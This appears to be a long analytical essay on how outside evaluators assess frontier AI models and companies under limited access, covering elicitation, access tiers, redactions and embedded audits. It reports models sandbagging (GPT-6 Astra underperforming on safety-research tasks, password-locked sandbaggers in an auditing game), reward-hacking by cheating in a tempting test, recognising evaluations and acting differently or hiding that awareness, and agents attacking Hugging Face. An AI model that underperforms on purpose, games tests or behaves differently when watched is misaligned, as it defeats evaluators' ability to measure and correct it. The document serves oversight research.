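Evaluators who test a model themselves depend less on what the company publishes, but poor access also distorts their results. In tests for dangerous capabilities, completing a task shows that the model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave it poor instructions, too few attempts or no tools. The score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. Weaker access tends to lower the score further, which makes the model look safer than it is.

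A cautious grader has to treat a gap in the evidence from a capability test differently from a gap on a scorecard of company practices. On the scorecard, the grader counts a missing item as 0. But on a test of how well a model can hack, 0 is the most reassuring result possible, so the grader should assume that the model can do more than anyone has observed. Scoring every gap as 0 would reward companies for obstructing capability tests.

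### Elicitation

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses "elicitation" for techniques that recover a model's true capability by removing whatever makes it underperform. Better instructions and more attempts are simple forms of elicitation. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the task is a stronger form but needs more access than an ordinary customer has.

Suppose a model solves 20 out of 100 hacking tasks when an evaluator tests it through an API, and 45 after fine-tuning. If the company had allowed only the API test, the evaluator could have reported that the model solves at least about a fifth of such tasks. The usual 95% margin of error would run from about 13% to 29%, which doesn't include 45%, because it accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen. Using 1,000 tasks would narrow the range to about 18–23%, which is more precise but still far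 below 45%.

Weak access can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but rarely that it is safe. If the company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves 10% of the tasks, an API score of 20% shows that they are required. If the threshold is 40%, the same score doesn't show whether the model can reach it, and an evaluator who wrote that the model was below the threshold would be wrong.

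An evaluator who has tested an earlier model both through the API and with fine-tuning can use the change in its odds of success to estimate a new model's fine-tuned score. In the example, going from 20% to 45% raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.82, a factor of about 3.3. The same increase in odds would take a new model from 60% to about 83%, whereas multiplying its score by 2.25, the gain in the example, would give an impossible 135%. The 83% figure is reasonable for a best-estimate grade, but it assumes that the new model responds to fine-tuning as the old one did. Without that assumption, the top of the grade range is still 100%.

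A capability score can also be too high. The test questions may have been in the training data, or the fine-tuning may have taught the model something new as well as bringing out what it could already do. How much the second possibility matters depends on who else could do the same training. If the company publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, 45% is the right figure for judging misuse. Otherwise, it matters mainly in case someone steals the weights.

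The wording of a task can hide part of a model's ability. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an experiment in which OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when it described the work as capabilities research. A tester who used only the safety wording would have underestimated the model by more than a third. Marcus Williams commented that there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought the model might find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly.

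OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem in ordinary work, and in most of those sessions the model's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly. But even an evaluator with limited access can compare two wordings of the same task, because that requires only the ability to send requests.

### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026, separates three things a company can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

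| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: send requests, read answers and chains of thought, test checkpoints and helpful-only versions, switch classifiers on or off | Grey-box: fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data, change how it picks words, see the probability of each word and the classifiers' responses | White-box: inspect and change the computation inside the model, choose a custom training objective, test the classifiers separately |
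| Information | Standing instructions, broad topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, the company's statements about its own tests | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of the company's testing methods | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
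| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a significant jump in capability | Models whose release depends on the results |

Black-box testing can find a dangerous ability that shows up in the model's answers. Reading the chain of thought helps the tester distinguish a model that can't do something from one that is refusing. The main limit is that no one can try every possible request. If a model responds dangerously to one request in 10,000, a tester who sends 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous response.

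With grey-box access, the evaluator can see how likely the model was to produce a given answer, instead of asking repeatedly until the answer appears. This gives a more accurate estimate from fewer samples. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which raised the result from 20% to 45% in the invented example. White-box access lets the evaluator look for abilities and hidden behaviour that don't appear in the answers.

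More of one kind of access rarely makes up for too little of another. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers, is very hard to find from outside the model, even for an evaluator who has all the training data. Similarly, a large set of internal reports is of little use to an evaluator who has only three days to read it.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was too weak for serious audits. According to the 2026 taxonomy's summary of their case, black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and evaluators with little technical information struggle to check what a company reports. Companies mainly object that deeper access might leak the model. Casper and colleagues replied that a company can offer many of the deeper tests through a special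 interface or on its own premises, so that the weights never leave its computers. Casper also worked on the 2026 taxonomy, so the two papers' agreement isn't independent support for either.

Many evaluations have fallen short of even AL1. For example, outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper is also inconsistent about time. It says AL1 evaluators have too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, yet it sets their minimum at 20 business days, which it says elsewhere is enough to do both. The real difference between AL1 and AL2 is what evaluators can do to the model, above all whether they can fine-tune it.

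### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to the taxonomy, the Code allows "appropriate" to mean any of three standards:

- "Best practice" covers the methods that model providers accept as the best ways of assessing and reducing large-scale risks. The paper matches this to AL1.

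- "The state of the art" goes beyond that, to the forefront of research, governance and technology. The paper matches it to AL2.

- "More innovative" methods go further still, and the paper matches them to AL3.

This matching is the paper's own interpretation, and the paper says the Code allows others. A company that follows best practice doesn't necessarily comply with the Code.

The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. For monitoring after release, signatories must give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' chains of thought. The paper infers that evaluators should get the same versions before release, because the security risk is about the same. That seems sensible, since evaluators who first see these versions after release can't influence the decision to release the model.

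"Best practice" is a problematic standard because it depends on what companies already do. The paper concludes that signatories probably have to offer black-box access before release because OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon do so. If they all offered less access, the same reasoning would require less. The standard can also rise. In January 2026, the paper reported no known case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a model with unpublished weights. In November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, analyse its models from the inside. If that becomes common, it will be hard to describe white-box access as experimental.

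The paper argues that companies could offer AL2 now without much added security risk. The evidence on whether AL2 would make grades more accurate comes mostly from experiments in which researchers hide something in a model and ask other people to find it.

### Blind tests of auditors

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing experiment in which teams with different kinds of access to a model looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into it. The experiment inspired Taylor and colleagues to run a similar game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals what it can do. Their group included Marks and came from the AI Security Institute, the research nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. They added harmless decoy models to the game, so it also tested whether auditors would wrongly flag a harmless model as sandbagging.

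A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on certain tests unless the request contained a secret password. With the password, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it had the ability all along. The other three performed normally but could have odd behaviors, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion.

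A "blue team" of similar size had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different instructions and use probes, which are tools for finding signs of deception in a model's internal activity, but it couldn't train the models. It classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three that weren't sandbagging.

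In the second phase, the same team had another 80 person-hours with the same five models and could train them on up to 16 correct examples per test. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Training a sandbagger on a single correct example of a test was enough to bring out its full ability. The blue team struggled because the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which made them look like sandbaggers. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model is can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. This technique requires fine-tuning, which AL2 includes but AL1 doesn't.

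However, the red team had used a password to create the sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models' abilities may be easier to draw out than those of a model that hides them for reasons of its own. The training also worked only when the example came from the test on which the model was sandbagging, so an evaluator who doesn't think to test a particular ability could still miss it.

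A game with one team and five models is very weak evidence of how good auditors are in general. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. Two correct answers out of five are consistent with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%. The improvement from one correct answer to two is also hard to attribute to better access, since the blue team had spent longer with the models by then.

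Giving different teams different access would make a fairer comparison, but it takes several teams to rule out luck. Suppose two teams with deep access both find what the researchers hid, and two teams with only an API both fail. Even if access made no difference, the two successful teams would be the two with deep access one time in six. With three teams on each side, the chance that the three successful teams are all those with deep access falls to one in 20, which just meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

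Even in a small game, one success is enough to show that a method can work, and one failure by a competent team is enough to show that its methods aren't reliable. The game is therefore a good reason not to treat a clean result from 160 hours of auditing as proof that a model isn't sandbagging, but it can't be used to calculate how much to adjust a grade for poor access.

### When a model recognises the test

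An evaluator also needs to know whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) warns that models are getting better at recognising tests and may change their behaviour when they do. This can lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes clues that models notice, such as synthetic data and inconsistent responses from simulated tools. Newer models may recognise a test setting as artificial even if earlier models did not.

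OpenAI's warning draws on a study from a month earlier, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). The study compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model respected warnings it came across during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

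All six models did worse in the test cases than in the real ones, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. In 57–84% of the test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5–24% of the real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than recognising that it was a test. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

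Models that correctly guess a test's purpose might just be better at the task, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test can change the result. The size of the gap is less certain, because the test cases and the real ones were only roughly comparable.

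Other evidence points the opposite way. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* describes earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which models schemed less because they recognised that they were being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blogger put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed. The blogger calls these results very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may fit OpenAI's finding better than it first appears to.

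The lower-bound argument therefore doesn't apply to tests of behaviour. A model that writes a working cyberattack in a test can write one elsewhere, but a model that ignores half the warnings in a test might ignore more or fewer in real use. If OpenAI's gap applied to this model, it would respect about 60–87% of real warnings instead of 50%. Adding that difference to every model's grade would be a mistake, because the test may make the behaviour of a model like Fable 5.2 look better than it is.

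Evaluators can't avoid models that recognise tests by choosing other companies' models or waiting for the next release. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

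### Which access helps an evaluator notice

The easiest method is to read the model's chain of thought. It worked well in OpenAI's study, where the six models often wrote that they were in a test. It would have worked much less well for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which that model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it had noticed in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions, so an evaluator who counted only disclosures would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen when it had risen.

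White-box access can reveal that a model recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a review in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. The review found that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know that the results are less reliable but not how to correct them.

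With only API access, evaluators can measure the effect by changing what the model believes about the test and seeing whether its behaviour changes, as peralice did by adding one sentence. Comparing the test with real use gives stronger evidence, but it requires records of real use, which none of the taxonomy's three access levels include. A company could run the comparison itself and let outsiders review the method, as OpenAI did with its fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss.

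Redwood Research proposes measuring how good a model is at noticing audits and hiding bad behaviour from them, which would help graders decide how much weight to give a clean result. A clean audit deserves more trust if the model is poor at both, but auditors shouldn't expect to catch a model that is good at both, even if it is consistently working against its developers. The measurement is itself a capability test, so a low score gives only a lower bound on the model's ability to hide things.

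## Grades that rest on evidence readers cannot see

Better access helps the evaluator more than it helps the reader. An evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement may read a company's incident records and training logs, then publish only the conclusion that the risk is low. Readers can't check whether the records support that conclusion, so they have to take it on trust.

Buck Shlegeris calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report doesn't state. He doesn't mean the term as an accusation and says he will probably pick a different one. If an evaluator writes that a company's monitoring software checks 60% of what its AI agents do, readers only have to believe that the evaluator isn't lying. If the evaluator instead uses private facts to conclude that the monitoring looks adequate, readers also have to trust a judgement they can't examine.

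Sometimes the secret evidence is the evaluator's own. A tester may publish a model's score on dangerous biology questions but keep the questions private to prevent people from misusing them or training a model on them. Shlegeris puts most dangerous-capability tests in this group. He says METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report protects the company's secrets instead, and that scorecards such as AI Lab Watch involve no secrets.

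### What readers gain and lose

A grade based on unpublished evidence gives readers the opinion of someone who has seen more than they have. A company that would never publish its training methods may show them to a few people under contract, and most readers couldn't interpret the raw records anyway. But readers can't dispute the grade in detail. Someone who thinks a model's chain of thought is poor evidence of its intentions, for example, can't tell whether the evaluator's conclusion would hold without it. Other experts can't find the evaluator's mistakes either.

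A favourable conclusion should move a reader less if the evaluator could easily have reached it when the facts were bad. Suppose a reader thinks a company's monitoring is as likely to be adequate as not, and an evaluator with access approves adequate monitoring 90% of the time and inadequate monitoring 20% of the time. After an approval, the reader should put the probability that the monitoring is adequate at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

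If there is also a one-in-four chance that the evaluator would have approved the monitoring regardless of its quality, perhaps because the company chose which records to show, the probability drops to about 70%. Readers can't tell from the conclusion alone which figure to use, but knowing what the evaluator saw and who chose it would help.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains both stated facts and private judgements. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the models themselves that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low.

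Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its internal teams, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and its evidence that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for example that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability relevant to such thresholds. METR published the list but couldn't publish the answers.

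To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact staff privately. METR managed to interview only one person before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten knowledgeable employees would have contradicted an answer, a single interview had a 10% chance of finding one of them, and ten interviews would have had a 65% chance.

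Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A company can evidently be wrong about its own training, so a written assurance is worth more if someone asks what it is based on.

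METR told readers about that correction, so they know the relevant fact. They know less about Opus 4.1, because METR relied on redacted information when it agreed that Anthropic's argument also applied to that model. By Shlegeris's test, this conclusion rests on unstated facts, though METR at least said that it did.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, using four criteria:

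- Scope: what Anthropic removed, in general terms, and how much.

- Justification: whether METR accepted the reasons that Anthropic gave in public.

- Balance: whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency.

- Materiality: whether any redaction affected METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and reasonable. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains models, how its models differ, and the status of its internal research. METR confirmed that the public version marks every redaction where it occurs. The only redacted material that affected METR's assessment concerned the growth in computing power between models and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR couldn't verify the computing estimates directly and relied on Anthropic for them.

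The most useful criterion for a grader is materiality, meaning how much the case for a grade depends on the evidence that was removed. A company can weaken that case more by removing one number on which it rests than by removing twenty pages about its data filters.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and requested no changes. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. OpenAI had more say over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) states at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR was honest about this requirement, but readers can't tell from the notice whether the text would otherwise have been different.

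METR kept the basic method for Anthropic's later reports. The evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) includes five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR again tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence.

### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a single public assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. For the assessment, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models.

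METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication. They had no right to approve it, but they could have any non-public information about themselves removed or made anonymous.

Anonymous findings can inform a policymaker about the industry, but they are little use for grading a company. If a grader learns that one of four companies has a gap worth 20 points, but not which one, the best estimate is to take 5 points off each. That deduction is too much for three companies and too little for the fourth. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and Shlegeris says the report is very hard to use for that purpose.

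The agreement also let a company leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of its information. A grader can infer something from a company's silence only by knowing that the company had a chance to speak. Four companies took part, and readers can't know whether a fifth joined and left. Without this exit, METR might not have persuaded four competitors to join a first attempt, but the exit would be a poor feature of a permanent system.

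METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. It admits that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. The statement helps readers who have the same question as METR, but a reader who wants to know how well a particular company protects its model weights can't assume the missing details are irrelevant.

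### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator sees far more than someone who reviews a written report, so the terms of publication matter more. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published in October.

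Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement on 15 October, with three tiers of evaluator. According to Reuters, first-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee. METR's six researchers have third-tier rights. SecureBio has only first-tier rights, and its task is to check what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

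UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. It also reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its regulator the way Anthropic chose METR.

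News reports disagree about whether METR can see customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters reports that it can't. UA.News and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describe the same categories as things that Anthropic may remove from what METR publishes. If METR can study the architecture, its conclusions can take it into account even when METR can't describe it publicly. Otherwise, its conclusions have a gap that a list of redactions wouldn't reveal.

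OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give four organisations different tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement.

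- Transluce, a research lab, has about six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.

- Goodfire will look inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

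Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Such work may well make the models safer, but a grader should count it as evidence about the company only to the extent that Goodfire publishes its findings.

The table compares the five arrangements with the clearest terms.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Scope | Who decides on publication | What the company may redact | Can the evaluator describe redactions? |
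|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review for Anthropic | Unredacted report, some internal evidence, answers to questions | The report that Anthropic wrote | METR, after Anthropic checks for leaks | Confidential details, such as training methods | Yes, without revealing them |
| METR's report on four companies | Internal models, non-public information on their use | METR's choice of risk, with a process it worked out with the companies | METR, for companies that don't leave | Any non-public information about the company | Yes, but METR did so only for the most relevant |
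| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | OpenAI's monitoring system | Both sides agreed on a broad summary | Sensitive information | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Models, risks, incidents and practices | METR | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | Claims, models and periods agreed with OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, including their effect on its conclusions |

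METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest on nearly every point. The three-week pilot at OpenAI shows that deep access doesn't guarantee an informative published report. METR and Redwood were free to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations, and said they expected more transparency in future ones.

Much of the harm from letting a company approve publication comes from the reports it withholds. Suppose a company hires five evaluators who, like the one described earlier, each approve inadequate monitoring 20% of the time, and it releases only favourable reports. If the evaluators make their mistakes independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will approve inadequate monitoring. A reader who learns only that a favourable report exists should therefore be about 60% confident that the monitoring is adequate, not 82%. Announcing each evaluation before it is finished,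 as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their embedded evaluators, makes this selection much harder.

### Apollo's rules on redaction and attestation

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material looks bad.

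These rules prevent OpenAI from deleting an unwelcome conclusion, but it can still remove the evidence that makes the conclusion convincing. Almost anything inside an AI company could count as confidential, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality even when its real reason was embarrassment. Apollo might then publish a harsh conclusion with little visible support, which OpenAI could dispute. Apollo's right to explain how the redactions affected its argument is therefore essential.

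A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish information from them unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

There are good reasons for such a rule. An employee may be mistaken or out of date, or may describe one team's habits as the whole company's. An attestation also makes OpenAI answerable if the statement is false. But the rule lets OpenAI keep testimony out of the report when no document supports it, which is when testimony matters most.

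A refusal to attest is also easy to misread as an admission. Say an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, and Apollo thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineer is right. OpenAI would refuse to attest to the claim if it were false, and might also refuse if it were true and embarrassing. If OpenAI refuses 60% of the time when such a claim is true, a refusal should lower Apollo's confidence to about 71%. Even if OpenAI always refused, a refusal would leave Apollo's confidence at 80%.

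Readers don't know what the engineer said, but they can infer that it was probably false, secret or unflattering, because OpenAI has little reason to refuse to confirm a statement that is true, flattering and safe to publish. They could learn much more if OpenAI said whether it disputed the statement or was only unwilling to confirm it in public.

### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Critics say the November agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Altman pledged. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow. She says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve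 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

This last restriction is serious because employees with doubts can tell evaluators which questions to ask, but are less likely to do so if the company will know about the conversation. Apollo can suggest people to interview, and OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't yet approved, but neither helps an employee who wants to raise a concern discreetly.

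Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. They see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They know the company well but have an obvious grievance. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

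Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's control over scope and staff, and points to an earlier investigation that was short of time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had worse judgement than people. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves disclosed the delegation.

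OpenAI's main reply is that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments. It told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also says its protocols balance access against security and confidentiality. According to The Straits Times, AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals.

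ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that the agreements support its commitments under September's White House accord. That may be true, because the accord calls for independent assessment but not employee-like access. OpenAI's statement doesn't address the complaint about Altman's pledge, which went further than the accord.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it can't fully explain OpenAI's narrower terms, because Anthropic gave METR much broader access a month earlier despite the same lack. Anthropic's other evaluators also have limited rights, and both programmes are too new for anyone to know how the companies will apply the rules when a finding is embarrassing.

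Apollo's four claims are specific enough to test, and a thorough assessment of any one of them would be valuable despite its narrow scope. But a grader should use that assessment to grade only that claim, and treat most of OpenAI's safety practices as still unseen.

### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Some of these disputes would matter less if an evaluator could check a claim without learning the company's secrets, and the evaluator would also have fewer secrets to leak. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limits who within METR can see information at the most restricted level. METR (2026) disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys for models that were already public, and that attackers had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

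*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which the company and the evaluator each need something that the other would rather not reveal. The company wants to keep its weights private, and the evaluator wants to keep its test questions private because the company could train its next model on them.

One solution is confidential computing, which relies on chips that can seal off part of a computer's memory. In outline, it works like this:

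1. The company and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may output.

2. A computer loads the program into the sealed memory, which even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read.

3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program, and signs it.

4. Each side compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. If they match, the company sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the key to its encrypted questions.

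5. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output, such as the final score.

MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a pilot of this approach with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing. The extra computing cost was estimated at under 5%, based on the chipmaker NVIDIA's own measurements. Most of the expense came from negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

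The pilot still required trust in Google. Some of the code stayed proprietary, so outsiders couldn't inspect all of it, a limitation AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system to confirm what was in it, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running, which is a bigger problem for Google than it would be for a company that rents computers from an independent provider. Confidential computing is a promising trial method, but it is not yet an established way to settle a dispute between a company and an evaluator.

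Cryptography offers stronger guarantees in principle. A company could publish a fingerprint of its weights and then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model with those weights gave certain answers, without revealing the weights. Secure multi-party computation could let the company and the evaluator run a calculation together while each kept its own inputs hidden. Both methods need far more computing than running the model alone, which has made them hard to use on large models.

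A much simpler technique, already mature, is for the company to publish a fingerprint of its unredacted safety report on the day the evaluator publishes a conclusion. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the fingerprint, but if the company releases the full text two years later, when the trade secrets in it are stale, anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed. The evaluator would need to confirm at the start that the fingerprint matched the version it had read. Readers would still have to wait for the evidence, but the company and the evaluator would know that others might eventually check their work.

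These methods are better suited to testing models than to grading companies. They can show that a particular model got a particular score, and perhaps that customers use the same model. They can't show that an incident log is complete or that staff follow the written procedure, because a false record also has a valid fingerprint.

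## Changing a grade as access grows or shrinks

An evaluator who gains access to a company will often change the company's grade, even if nothing inside the company has changed. Readers may take a higher grade as a sign of safer behaviour, so the evaluator needs to tell them whether the company improved or the evaluator learned more.

### A better company or better evidence

The company in the earlier example scores 70 on six criteria and withholds evidence on four, so its grade could fall anywhere from 42 to 82. If it now shows the evaluator two of the four missing items and scores 60 on each, the bottom of the range rises to 54 and the top falls to 74. A conservative grade, which uses the bottom of the range, goes up by 12 points even though the practices being graded haven't changed.

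If both items score 0, the conservative grade stays at 42, because the evaluator had already counted them as 0. The top of the range falls from 82 to 62. A best-estimate grade that had counted each missing item as 50 would fall from 62 to 52.

Now suppose the company keeps all four items secret but raises its six visible scores from 70 to 90. Its conservative grade again rises from 42 to 54, but its range becomes 54 to 94, which is still 40 points wide. Better evidence about an unchanged company always produces a narrower range that lies inside the old one. If the company ends up above its old maximum of 82, it must have improved, unless the evaluator made a mistake or changed the criteria.

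The range can't always separate disclosure from improvement, because a company may disclose some practices and improve others in the same month. The evaluator should ask when each newly disclosed practice began. If the two items that score 60 were already in place last year, the evaluator should restate last year's range as 54 to 74 and measure progress from there. Without this correction, the company gets credit for improving when it only disclosed more, and a rival that disclosed its practices years ago seems to have made no progress. Credit analysts face the same problem when a borrower's rating rises as it starts to cooperate.

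### What an interview or a test is worth

Access ranges from a friendly meeting to an independent test, and these don't deserve equal credit. The value of evidence depends on how much more likely a good company is to produce it than a bad one.

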